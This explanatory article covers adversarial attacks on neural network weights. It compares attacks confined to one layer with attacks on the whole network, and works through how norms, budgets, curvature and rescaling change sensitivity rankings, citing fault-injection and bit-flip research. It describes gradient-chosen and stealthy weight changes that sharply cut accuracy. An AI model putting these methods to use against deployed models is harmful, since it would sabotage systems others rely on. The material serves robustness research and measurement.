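# Adversarial attacks on the parameters of single layers and of whole neural networks

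## What is a parameter attack, and what does it mean to confine one to a layer?

A parameter attack is a deliberate change to the stored weights of a trained neural network, meant to cause a particular kind of damage, such as lower accuracy or the wrong label on one chosen image. The better-known adversarial attack, called an input attack below, changes the data the network receives, not the network itself. For example, an attacker adds faint noise to a photograph of a stop sign, and the classifier misclassifies it. A network's output depends on its weights as well as its inputs, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, called the weights "a source of vulnerability of equal importance", although most research has focused on inputs.

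In an attack confined to one layer, the attacker may change only that layer's parameters, and by no more than a set amount. The layer's sensitivity is the worst damage possible within that limit. It measures how much the network relies on the exact values in that layer. Sensitivity can also be measured in reverse, by the smallest change to the layer that causes a given amount of damage.

### Layers, logits and loss

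A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies the list by a table of weights (the weight matrix), usually adds a further set of numbers called biases, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Leaving out the biases, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, write a network of L layers as

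f(x) = W^L ρ(W^(L−1) … ρ(W^1 x) …)

where x is the input, W^k is the weight matrix of layer k and ρ is the non-linear function. The numbers that travel from one layer to the next are the activations. Weights and biases together make up the parameters, which training adjusts and which then stay fixed while the network is in use.

Tsai and colleagues tested their theory on a small network that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels. Its four layers have 128, 64, 32 and 10 outputs, for a total of 110,912 weights. The first layer has 100,352 of these and the last has only 320. Layer sizes are commonly this uneven in much larger networks too, which complicates any comparison between layers.

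The ten outputs of the last layer are the logits, one score for each digit, and the network chooses the digit with the highest score. The softmax function can turn the logits into probabilities. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. If an image of a 3 scores 4.1 for "3", 3.5 for "8" and less for every other digit, the margin is 0.6, and a disturbance that lowers the margin by more than 0.6 produces an error.

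The loss measures how badly the network does on labelled examples. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. The gradient with respect to the input gives the same rate for each pixel. Training uses the weight gradient to lower the loss, and attackers use either gradient to raise it.

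### Two optimisation problems

Written as mathematics, the two attacks look almost identical.

Input attack: choose d to maximise Loss(w; x + d, y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Parameter attack: choose a to maximise Loss(w + a; D), subject to ‖a‖ ≤ ε

The weights are w, x is one input, y is its correct label and D is a set of labelled examples. The double bars denote the size of the change, and ε is the budget, the largest size allowed. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization*, describe the defences against the two attacks as "exact counterparts". Both aim to limit, through training, the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget. They also split the parameters into those the attacker may change and those that stay fixed, which is enough notation to describe a layer-wise attack.

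A change d affects only one image, whereas a change a stays in the network and affects every later prediction. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) contrasts a "local" worst case, found separately for each example, with a "global" one for the whole model. The wider reach of a parameter change helps an attacker who wants to ruin a classifier, since one change works on all later inputs, but it hinders an attacker who wants a few particular mistakes and no others. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Sneaking Attack*, give this wider reach as one of two reasons for thinking parameter attacks are harder than input attacks. The other is that parameters usually far outnumber pixels. The digit network above has about 140 weights for every pixel.

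An attack can maximise a quantity other than the average loss. Zhao and colleagues work with logits, because in a well-trained network one class tends to dominate the probabilities, which gives an optimiser little useful signal. Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, look for small weight changes that leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged but lower adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under any input attack within a stated budget. Testing the altered network on clean images would therefore not reveal the damage.

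### Norms and budgets

"Size" has several meanings, and four of them recur in this literature. The L0 norm counts the weights that change. (Strictly it is not a norm, but everyone calls it one.) The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any one weight. Take a layer with just four weights and three ways of altering it:

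| Change to the four weights | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

All three changes have the same Euclidean length. An L∞ budget of 0.3 would allow only the last, and an L0 budget of one weight would allow only the first. Zhao and colleagues minimise the L0 norm when considering hardware, because memory is harder to tamper with when more values must be altered. They minimise the L2 norm when they want the change to have as little influence as possible. Sun and colleagues limit both the size of the change and the number of weights it alters.

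A fixed budget allows every layer the same absolute change. A relative budget is a set fraction of the size of the weights under attack, so a layer with large weights may change by more. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* uses a relative budget because typical weight size differs between layers, and because multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the function a ReLU network computes unchanged.

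The second reason matters more, as a toy example shows. A network with one weight in each of two layers, 2 and then 3, turns an input of 1 into an output of 6. Rescaling the weights to 20 and 0.3 leaves the output unchanged for every input. But if an attack adds 0.1 to the second weight, the output rises to 6.2 in the original network and to 8 in the rescaled one, because rescaling has made the second layer ten times as sensitive to a fixed change. With a relative budget of 5 percent, both outputs rise to 6.3. However, a relative budget allows almost no change to a layer whose weights are all close to zero, even if a small change there could have a large effect.

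### One layer, a named group, or everything

Tsai and colleagues treat the scope of an attack as a set of layer numbers. The set may contain one layer, several, or all L of them, and every layer outside it keeps its original weights. A layer-wise attack in this sense can target a single layer or a named group of layers, which need not be adjacent. Sun and colleagues compare parameters by position, lower layers against higher ones, and also by type, with all the convolution filters in one group and all the normalisation layers (which rescale activations to a standard range) in another.

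In the analysis by Tsai and colleagues, each layer has its own budget, so an attack on all layers has a larger total budget than an attack on one. In other set-ups, the layers share a single budget. A comparison between one-layer and whole-network attacks means little unless we know which arrangement applies.

The other layers still affect the outcome of an attack on one layer, even when they are held fixed. For a change to a single layer before the last, Tsai and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much the gap between two logits can change. The limit grows with the budget, the size of the activations that enter the layer, and the size of the weights in all the layers that follow. The same weight matrix would therefore have a different sensitivity elsewhere in the network, or in a network with larger weights in the later layers.

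A layer's sensitivity to changes in its own weights is different from how much its activations shift when an attacker alters an input image, which researchers also measure layer by layer. Before the non-linear function, a layer with weights W and incoming activations z computes Wz. Changing the weights by A moves the result by Az, whose size depends on how large the incoming activations are. If the attacker changes the network's input instead, the incoming activations shift by some amount s and the result moves by Ws. The size of Ws depends on how strongly the existing weights stretch s, and s depends on all the earlier layers. A layer with small weights and large incoming activations can therefore damp an input attack and still be fragile to changes in its own weights.

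The network as a whole can also resist one kind of attack without resisting the other. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that training against small weight changes somewhat improved resistance to input attacks, but training against large ones reduced it. The paper's explanation is that the network uses capacity to withstand weight changes that it would otherwise have used to withstand input attacks.

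### Deliberate changes and other changes

Weights change for many reasons besides attacks. Memory chips suffer faults, analogue hardware drifts, and engineers round weights to fewer digits (quantisation) or set some of them to zero (pruning) to save space. Sun and colleagues use the term "parameter corruption" for both attacks and several of these other changes. When measuring sensitivity, the important distinction is between changes chosen to do harm and all others.

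Parameter changes chosen using the gradient can do far more damage than random changes of the same size. Sun and colleagues changed each parameter of ResNet-34, an image classifier with 72.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet, by 0.001. When they chose at random whether to raise or lower each parameter, accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original. When they used the gradient to choose, it fell to 22.2 percent, because the effects of the changes on the loss added up instead of mostly canceling. Larger random changes also do damage, and at 0.01 per parameter they cut accuracy to 30.3 percent.

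Rounding and pruning fall between accident and attack. If an engineer rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.02, no weight moves by more than 0.01, so rounding can do no more harm than the worst attack with an L∞ budget of 0.01. (A gradient method only approximates the worst attack, so the harm it measures is not quite a guaranteed upper bound.) Pruning can change a very large number of weights and do little damage, because the engineer chooses the weights that matter least to the network's performance.

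Hardware faults can belong to either category. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (Khalid, Hanif and Shafique, 2021) surveys how an attacker can deliberately induce them, both in stored data and in the circuits that do the arithmetic. Only faults in the stored weights are parameter attacks in the sense used here. They are commonly bit flips, which change one stored binary digit, and the norms are a poor measure of bit flips. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a weight of 0.15625 in the usual 32-bit format. Flipping one of its minor digits yields 0.15625828, while flipping the top digit of its exponent yields about 5 × 10^37. Both changes have an L0 norm of one, but the second is vastly larger by any other norm.

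### The first parameter attacks

Research on parameter attacks began in hardware security. In *Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (2017), Liu, Wei and colleagues set out to show that faults in a network's parameters could make it misclassify a chosen input. According to *Bit-Flip Fault Attack* (2025), altering a single bias could be enough. Liu and colleagues also proposed a second scheme that, according to *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022), took stealth into account, unlike the single-bias scheme.

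Two years later, Zhao and colleagues designed their "fault sneaking" attack to be stealthy. It aims to give several chosen images chosen wrong labels while all other images keep their correct ones. In a like-for-like comparison, it lowered accuracy by 0.8 percent on handwritten digits and 1.0 percent on CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, while the earlier method lowered it by 3.86 and 2.35 percent. In the networks they tried, the attack could change the labels of only about ten images, a limit they interpreted as a measure of the networks' tolerance to such faults.

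Bit-flip attacks appeared in 2019 and had a blunter aim. According to *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, the first was meant to make a network answer at random by flipping a few bits. Networks were known to lose accuracy gradually under pruning and noise, and in one earlier experiment random errors in 2,600 of 2.5 million parameters had reduced accuracy by no more than 5 percent. Hong and colleagues tested this apparent resilience in 19 image classifiers and found that most had at least one parameter in which a single well-placed flip destroyed over 90 percent of the accuracy. Research on such attacks continues, for example in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), and now extends to large language models.

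These attackers wanted to know whether a network would break, and looked at layers mainly to find weak points. *Bit-Flip Fault Attack* still says that most fault attacks overlook the differences between layers. Sun and colleagues instead used the parameter attack as a measurement. They defined it for any chosen group of parameters as the largest increase in loss that a limited change to the group can cause, and computed it for one part of a network after another.

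## How does the choice of norm change which layer looks most sensitive?

The choice of norm can reverse the ranking. A large layer with small gradients may look twenty times as sensitive as a small layer under one norm and only a fifth as sensitive under another, although the network, the data and the loss stay the same. The reason becomes clear from the indicator that Sun and colleagues use to measure sensitivity:

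Δmax = the largest value of Loss(w + a; D) − Loss(w; D) over all allowed changes a

Here w contains only the weights under attack, such as those of one layer, and an allowed change stays within the budget ε and any cap on the number of weights changed. The loss depends on the weights in too complicated a way for anyone to find this maximum exactly in a realistic network, so Sun and colleagues estimate it from the gradient.

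### From a budget to a formula

For a small change, the loss rises by roughly the gradient times the change, added up over the k weights under attack:

Loss(w + a) − Loss(w) ≈ g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + … + g_k a_k

The attacker wants to make this sum as large as the budget permits, and the best way to allocate the budget depends on the norm.

Under an L∞ budget of ε, each weight can move by up to ε regardless of how far the others move. The attacker moves every weight by the full ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient gᵢ. Each weight then adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss, for a total of ε‖g‖₁.

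An L1 constraint limits the total absolute change across all the weights to ε. Each unit of change to weight i can raise the loss by |gᵢ|, so the attacker puts the whole change into the weight with the largest gradient magnitude, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖∞.

Under an L2 budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum to ‖g‖₂‖a‖₂. The attacker reaches that limit by making the change proportional to the gradient, a = εg/‖g‖₂, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₂.

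In all three cases the estimate is the budget times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the largest value the sum can take when the change has size one. L1 and L∞ are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual. For a general Lp budget, the dual is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and the size of the best change to each weight is proportional to |gᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). That power is zero for L∞, so all weights move by the same amount. It grows without limit as p approaches 1, so the attack concentrates on fewer and fewer weights. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (Zhong, Milsom and Murray, 2026) derives the same rule for any norm, with an error that shrinks faster than the budget.

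For a layer-wise attack, g contains only the gradients of the chosen layer. A single backward pass, as used in training, computes the gradients of all layers, so ranking every layer by this formula takes little more computation than assessing one.

### Two layers and four rankings

Suppose layer A has 10,000 weights of size 0.01, each with a gradient of size 0.01, and layer B has 100 weights of size 1, each with a gradient of size 0.05. The signs may vary. In the last row of the table, the budget is a fraction r of the Euclidean length of the layer's weights. That length is 1 for A and 10 for B.

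| Budget | First-order damage | Layer A | Layer B | More sensitive layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ of ε | ε‖g‖₁ | 100ε | 5ε | A, 20 times |
| L2 of ε | ε‖g‖₂ | 1ε | 0.5ε | A, twice |
| L1 of ε | ε‖g‖∞ | 0.01ε | 0.05ε | B, 5 times |
| L2 of r‖w‖₂ | r‖w‖₂‖g‖₂ | 1r | 5r | B, 5 times |

Layer size explains the first three rows. When all gradients in a layer have the same size, the damage is proportional to the number of weights under L∞ and to the square root of that number under L2, but doesn't depend on it under L1. Layer A has 100 times as many weights as B and gradients a fifth as large, so the ratios of A to B are 100/5, 10/5 and 1/5. Layer sizes can differ even more in real networks. If all the gradients in the digit network of Tsai and colleagues were equal, its large first layer would be about 314 times as sensitive as its small last one under L∞, 18 times as sensitive under L2, and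 equally sensitive under L1.

The right norm therefore depends on what might happen to the weights. A memory fault that changes one weight by a fixed amount is closest to the L1 row, where B is more sensitive. Rounding moves every weight a little, which suggests using L∞, where A is more sensitive. But if the rounding step is proportional to the largest weight in each layer, each weight in B may move 100 times as far as each weight in A, and B is again five times as sensitive.

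Capping the number of weights an attacker can change allows a gradual move between these cases. With a cap of n, the attacker keeps the n largest gradients and applies the same formula to them. Under L∞, the damage is 0.01nε in layer A and 0.05nε in layer B, but B has only 100 weights, so its damage stays at 5ε for larger caps. B is five times as sensitive for any cap up to 100, the layers tie at 500, and A is more sensitive above that. Under L2 they tie at 2,500. When Sun and colleagues compared the parts of a network, they allowed changes to only 10 or 100 weights, which stops a large layer from looking fragile merely because it has more weights to change. A large layer still gives the attacker more weights to search for a few extreme gradients.

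Choosing the weights with the largest gradients is correct only if all weights can move equally far. Bit flips move different weights by different amounts, so the attacker has to compare each weight's gradient times the distance it moves.

### Why random noise misses the worst case

Adding random noise to a layer's weights and measuring how much the loss rises is a simpler test, but it almost always misses the worst case. To first order, a random change that uses the full L2 budget changes the loss by |cos θ| times the maximum, where θ is the angle between the change and the gradient. For a layer with k weights, the squared cosines between any direction and k mutually perpendicular axes add up to one. The average squared cosine is therefore 1/k, so random noise typically has about 1/√k of the maximum effect.

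With a million weights, about two thirds of random changes capture less than one thousandth of the maximum change in loss, and 95 percent capture less than two thousandths. Half of random changes lower the loss instead of raising it. Trying more of them hardly helps, because the chance that a random change captures even 1 percent of the maximum is less than one in 10²². Sun and colleagues give the exact distribution, in which the probability density of capturing a share x is proportional to (1 − x²) raised to the power (k − 3)/2, where k is the number of weights.

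A further test on a language model used 10,000 random parameter changes with an L2 budget of 0.0005, and 99.5 percent of them altered the loss by less than 0.00007. The first-order estimate for the worst change was 0.044, over 600 times as large. The theory had predicted a limit of 0.000025 for the random changes, so their effect was nearly three times as large as expected, but still harmless.

Noise also distorts the comparison between layers, because its effect is a smaller fraction of the worst case in a large layer than in a small one. If each weight moves by ε in a random direction, the typical first-order effect is ε‖g‖₂, while the worst case is ε‖g‖₁. In layer A the typical effect is ε, which is 1 percent of the worst case of 100ε. In layer B it is 0.5ε, which is 10 percent of the worst case of 5ε. Under noise, A therefore appears only twice as sensitive as B, although the ratio of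 their first-order worst cases is 20.

In the ResNet-34 test on ImageNet, an adversarial change of 0.001 per weight cut accuracy from 72.5 to 22.2 percent, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. An adversarial change of 0.0001 per weight reduced accuracy to 62.2 percent, and one of 0.01 reduced it to 0.1 percent, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, an adversarial change of 0.001 per weight cut the same architecture's accuracy from 94.3 to 36.1 percent, and changes with random signs again had no visible effect.

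Sun and colleagues calculated the ImageNet gradients on the validation images, because the training set was so large, and then measured accuracy on the same images. This fits their definition, which concerns the loss on one stated dataset, but it doesn't show how well the parameter change would work on other images. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that the overlap was not essential, because accuracy still collapsed there when they took the gradients from the training images.

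The first-order theory does not fully explain the results of this test. Under that theory, random signs could need a budget thousands of times as large as chosen signs to do equal harm, because ResNet-34 has about 22 million weights. In the test, ten times the budget was nearly enough, with accuracy at 30.3 percent after random changes of 0.01. Most of that damage probably came from the curvature of the loss, which the first-order formula leaves out.

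### When the first-order estimate fails

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the original weights, and the slope changes as the weights move. The next term in the approximation accounts for this:

Loss(w + a) − Loss(w) ≈ g·a + ½ aᵀHa

The Hessian H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describe how the slope along each weight changes as each weight moves. Zhang and colleagues show that for random changes of length ε to k weights, the slope term averages out to zero and the curvature term averages tr(H)ε²/(2k), where tr(H) is the sum of H's diagonal entries. The average effect of noise therefore depends on the average curvature over all directions, while the effect of a small worst-case attack depends on the slope in the steepest direction.

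The ranking of layers can depend on the budget as well as the norm, because the damage from curvature grows with the square of the budget. Suppose the largest curvature in any direction is 20 in layer A and 100 in layer B, and that in each layer the gradient points in that direction. Under an L2 budget of 0.01, the worst change adds 0.011 to the loss in A and 0.010 in B. Under a budget of 0.1, it adds 0.2 in A and 0.55 in B. Layer B overtakes A at a budget of 0.0125, whereas the first-order formula ranks A higher at every budget.

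Sun and colleagues prove that, for an L2 budget ε and no cap on the number of weights changed, the worst possible change does at most 1 + Lε/(2‖g‖₂) times the damage of the gradient-based change, where L is the largest curvature within the budget. In layer A this factor is 1.1 for a budget of 0.01 and 2 for a budget of 0.1. The bound is much weaker for L∞, where the error term also grows with the number of weights. Both results assume that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) throughout the region the attack can reach, which is not guaranteed in a real network.

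The limit also becomes useless as the gradient shrinks, and training is designed to shrink it. At an exact minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, so the first-order formula gives every layer a sensitivity of zero and only curvature can distinguish the layers. For an L2 budget of ε, the worst increase in loss is about ½ε² times the largest curvature. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) uses this approximation to connect the Hessian to the worst loss nearby. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (2026) defines corresponding measures of curvature for other norms, including some that treat each layer as a separate block.

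A practical remedy is to take many small steps instead of one large one. Zhang and colleagues move the weights slightly, recalculate the gradient, and repeat. Whenever the total change exceeds the budget, they replace it with the nearest allowed change. With an L2 budget of 0.1, a single gradient step reduced the accuracy of ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10 from 94.5 to 82.8 percent, while the multi-step attack reduced it to 55.1 percent.

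The difference was even larger for a model that translates English into Vietnamese. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 30.64 before any attack. With an L∞ budget of 0.0005, a single-step attack lowered it to 30.03 and a multi-step attack lowered it to 6.66. The model would have looked robust if tested only with the single-step attack. The multi-step attack may also miss the worst case, so its result is only a lower bound on the model's sensitivity.

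### How rescaling changes the ranking

Fixed budgets would still have the rescaling problem seen earlier in the toy network with one weight per layer, even if the worst case were calculated exactly. Multiplying one layer's parameters by a positive number c and dividing the next layer's weights by c preserves the output, because ReLU(cx) = c ReLU(x).

If rescaling makes a weight ten times as large, the weight must move ten times as far to have the same effect, so its gradient is a tenth of what it was. Dinh and colleagues prove the general rule that multiplying one layer by c and dividing the next by c divides the first layer's gradients by c and multiplies the second's by c. The curvature within each layer changes in the same direction as its gradients, but by a factor of c².

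Suppose a yes-or-no classifier has two adjacent layers, A and B. Layer A turns 100 numbers into 100 others, ReLU follows, and layer B combines the results into one score. If we multiply A's weights by 10 and divide B's by 10, every weight in both layers has size 0.1, and the gradients are 0.001 in A and 0.5 in B.

| Budget | More sensitive layer before | More sensitive layer after |
|---|---|---|
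| L∞ of ε | A, 20 times | B, 5 times |
| L2 of ε | A, twice | B, 50 times |
| L1 of ε | B, 5 times | B, 500 times |
| L2 of r‖w‖₂ | B, 5 times | B, 5 times |

The rescaling divides every fixed-budget ratio of A to B by 100, and a different factor could have produced any ratio. Dinh and colleagues used such rescaling to challenge the popular idea that networks perform well on new data when their loss is flat around the trained weights. They showed that for almost any minimum, there is another with arbitrarily high curvature and exactly the same predictions.

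How much this problem matters depends on why layer sensitivity is being measured. Someone protecting a particular file of weights can reasonably use a fixed budget, because a fault that changes a stored number by 0.1 does more harm in the rescaled layer B than in the original. But a fixed-budget ranking cannot support a claim about how important a layer is to the function the network computes, because different sets of weights can compute the same function and give different rankings. Comparisons between separately trained networks have the same weakness, since their layers may differ in scale in ways that do not affect their predictions.

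### Which measures survive rescaling, and what do they cost?

A budget proportional to the length of the layer's weights takes almost no extra computation and solves the problem for whole layers, as the last row of the table shows, but it fails when the rescaling affects a single neuron. Suppose another ReLU layer comes before A. We divide all the weights (and any bias) that feed one of its neurons by 100, and multiply by 100 the hundred weights in A that multiply that neuron's output. The function is unchanged, but the length of A's weights rises from 1 to about 10, while the length of its gradient hardly falls. The relative L2 damage in A therefore rises from 1r to about 10r, and A now looks twice as sensitive as B, although B has not changed.

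In *ASAM*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) reject layer-wide budgets for this reason, whether based on the Euclidean or spectral norm of the weight matrix. Their "adaptive sharpness" measures each change relative to the weight it alters or, in another version, to the convolution filter that contains the weight. In the per-weight version, the first-order damage is the budget times the dual norm of the products |wᵢgᵢ|, where gᵢ is the gradient for weight wᵢ. Rescaling multiplies a weight and divides its gradient by the same factor, so the products stay the same.

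The norm still matters when changes are measured as fractions of the weights. Suppose the product of weight and gradient is 0.0001 in layer A and 0.05 in layer B. If every weight may change by the same fraction, B is five times as sensitive as A. If the L2 norm of the fractional changes is limited instead, B is 50 times as sensitive. Rescaling the weights doesn't affect either comparison, but we still have to choose between a norm that favors spreading the changes over many weights and one that favors concentrating them in a few.

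The extra computation is small, and *Do Sharpness-based Optimizers Improve Generalization in Medical Image Analysis?* (2024) calls it negligible, but relative budgets have more serious drawbacks. A weight of exactly zero cannot change under a purely relative budget. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to the size of every weight, which keeps the calculation stable but makes the invariance inexact. They also find that biases need a fixed budget, because networks can shift biases, as well as rescale them, without altering the loss.

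There is some evidence that removing the effect of scale makes the measurement more informative. Kwon and colleagues trained networks with different settings and compared each network's sharpness with its generalisation gap, the difference between its loss on new data and on training data. The rank correlation was 0.174 for fixed L2 budgets and 0.636 for adaptive ones. For L∞ budgets, it was 0.257 and 0.616. Kwon and colleagues compared whole networks, so their results support the adaptive measure in general but don't show that it ranks layers correctly.

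Work from 2026 has revived interest in the spectral norm, which treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list. The spectral norm of a change to the weights is the largest factor by which that change can stretch any list of incoming activations. A spectral budget therefore limits how far the layer's output can move, which arguably matters more than the size of individual weights. The dual of the spectral norm is the nuclear norm, the sum of the gradient matrix's singular values (how much the matrix stretches its input along certain perpendicular directions). The worst change within the budget keeps the gradient's directions but stretches by the same amount along each of them.

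In the two-layer example, layer B has only one row, so its gradient has one singular value and its damage under the spectral norm is 0.5ε, the same as under L2. The nuclear norm of layer A's gradient can be anywhere from 1 to 10, depending on how its positive and negative entries are arranged. Layer A is therefore between two and twenty times as sensitive as B, even though the sizes of its gradient entries stay the same. If the data consist of a single example, the gradient of a fully connected layer has only one nonzero singular value, so the spectral and L2 results are the same.

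Computing singular values for every layer takes a lot of compute, so Zhong and colleagues approximate the worst change with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, three in their ImageNet experiments. They give biases and other parameters that do not form a matrix a separate Euclidean budget, because spectral and Euclidean norms are not in comparable units. A fixed spectral budget also makes a layer's apparent sensitivity depend on its scale. If layer A's weights become ten times as large and another layer is scaled down to keep the network's output the same, the nuclear norm of layer A's gradient falls by a factor of ten.

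Zhong and colleagues used these worst-case changes to train networks, and the effect of the norm on accuracy depended on the optimiser. With Muon, which also treats weights as matrices, ResNet-50 reached 78.55 percent accuracy on ImageNet when the change to each layer was limited by its spectral norm and 77.49 percent when it was limited by its Euclidean norm. With a conventional optimiser the figures were almost equal, at 77.77 and 77.67 percent. A norm that is useful for training need not be the best one for finding fragile layers.

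Another solution is to measure a change to the weights by its effect on the network's predictions. The Fisher information matrix F measures how quickly the predicted probabilities shift as the weights move, and it gives a change a the size √(aᵀFa). *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proves that sharpness measured this way does not change under smooth reparametrisations that preserve the network's function. If F is invertible, the largest first-order damage from a change of size ε is ε√(gᵀF⁻¹g), where g is the gradient of the loss.

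The Fisher matrix is hard to compute and store because it has an entry for every pair of weights, or 100 million entries for layer A alone. A Fisher budget also allows only a small change to a layer if that change would have a large effect on the predictions, which cancels much of the fragility that the measurement was supposed to detect. The result indicates how harmful a given shift in the predictions can be more than how easily an attacker could cause it.

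Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, multiply the weights along each path from an input of the network to an output. Rescaling doesn't change these products, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancel out. When the weights change, the network's output can change by at most the sum of the absolute changes in these products, multiplied by the largest input value or 1, whichever is larger.

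The toy network with weights 2 and 3 has a single path with a product of 6. Adding 0.1 to the second weight changes the product by 0.2. In the rescaled version, with weights 20 and 0.3, the same addition changes it by 2, and the path measure correctly treats this change as ten times as large. For an attack on one layer of a simple network without biases, the path distance is equivalent to an L1 norm that scales the change in each weight by the strength of the paths through it. The first-order attack then changes the weight with the largest gradient relative to that strength.

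*Path-conditioned training* (2026) puts the number of paths in ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier, at about 10⁵³, which is too many to list. Gonon and colleagues can instead calculate the sum of the absolute products in one pass through the network, which took 15 milliseconds for ResNet18 on a modern graphics processor. Two such passes give the exact distance between two sets of weights if every weight has moved towards zero, as in pruning, or every weight has moved away from it. For other changes, they give only a lower limit on the distance. The bound also requires that no weight changes sign, a condition an attacker has no reason to meet, and it does not cover the attention mechanism used in language models.

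Attention also causes problems for the measures that need less compute. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have symmetries beyond rescaling. For example, standard attention compares words by multiplying the outputs of two weight matrices, the query and key matrices. Multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix and the key matrix by that matrix's inverse (suitably transposed) leaves the result unchanged. This mixes the weights within each matrix and changes the products |wᵢgᵢ|, so a per-weight relative budget can give two different sensitivities for the same function. The Fisher measure still gives only one, but it needs much more compute.

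## How much more can an attack do when it may change every layer?

An attack on every layer may do many times as much damage as an attack on the most sensitive layer alone, or it may do no more. For small changes, the extra damage depends on the norm, on whether the layers share one budget, and on how much their sensitivities differ. For larger changes, it also depends on how changing one layer alters the effect of changing another.

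### One budget for the whole network

To first order, the effect of a whole-network attack is the sum of its effects in the separate layers, so the attacker only has to decide how to divide the budget among them.

Under L∞, each weight has its own limit, so the attacker can carry out the best one-layer attack on every layer at once, and the damages add up. Under L1, the attacker puts the whole budget into the weight with the largest gradient anywhere in the network, so an attack on that weight's layer alone does just as much damage.

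Under L2, the attacker gives each layer a share. If layer k has a gradient of length G_k and receives a change of length ε_k, the damage is

ε₁G₁ + ε₂G₂ + … + ε_L G_L, subject to ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_L² = ε²

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the attack does the most damage when each layer's share is proportional to the length of its gradient. The damage is then ε√(G₁² + G₂² + … + G_L²), the square root of the sum of the squared one-layer damages.

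In the earlier example, layer A has 10,000 weights with gradients of 0.01, and layer B has 100 weights with gradients of 0.05. The table compares attacks on one layer with attacks on both.

| Budget | A alone | B alone | Both, one shared budget | Both, a separate budget for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ of ε | 100ε | 5ε | 105ε | 105ε |
| L2 of ε | 1ε | 0.5ε | 1.12ε | 1.5ε |
| L1 of ε | 0.01ε | 0.05ε | 0.05ε | 0.06ε |

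With a shared L2 budget, the attacker changes A by 0.89ε and B by 0.45ε, and does only 12 percent more damage than an attack on A alone. The gain is small because A is twice as sensitive as B, and the combined damage depends on the squares of the sensitivities, which differ by a factor of four. If a network has 25 equally sensitive layers, a shared L2 budget makes the whole-network attack √25 = 5 times as damaging as an attack on any one layer. Under L∞ it is 25 times as damaging, and under L1 it is no more damaging than a single-layer attack.

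These factors are the largest possible for 25 layers, because unequal sensitivities always reduce the gain. If one layer is ten times as sensitive as each of the other 24, the L2 gain is a factor of only about 1.11, so a network with many layers can be almost as vulnerable through one layer as through all of them. The square of the L2 gain is the effective number of layers, which is 25 when the sensitivities are equal and about 1.24 in this example.

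Limiting how many weights an attacker may change gives results between those for L1 and L∞. Suppose the attacker may move any n weights by ε each. When n is 100, the best attack changes all of layer B and achieves 5ε, so access to A adds nothing. When n is 500, an attack on either layer alone achieves 5ε, while an attack on both changes all 100 weights in B and 400 in A to achieve 9ε. With no limit, attacking both layers achieves 105ε, 5 percent more than attacking A alone. Attacking both layers therefore helps most when the limit is intermediate.

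The smallest change that causes a given amount of damage shrinks by the same factors when an attack may change every layer. If each of 25 layers alone needs a change of length 0.5, a change spread over all of them needs a total length of only 0.1. In general, the inverse squares of the one-layer lengths add up to the inverse square of the whole-network length.

### A separate budget for each layer

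If each layer has its own budget, the attack doesn't have to split one budget among the layers, so the one-layer damages add up under every norm. With an L2 budget of ε for each of 25 equally sensitive layers, the whole-network attack does 25 times as much damage as a one-layer attack. A factor of five comes from spreading the change across layers, as before. The other factor of five comes from a larger total change, since 25 changes of length ε, one in each layer, combine into a change of length 5ε. The factor of 25 is not evidence that layers reinforce one another, because this calculation includes no interaction between layers.

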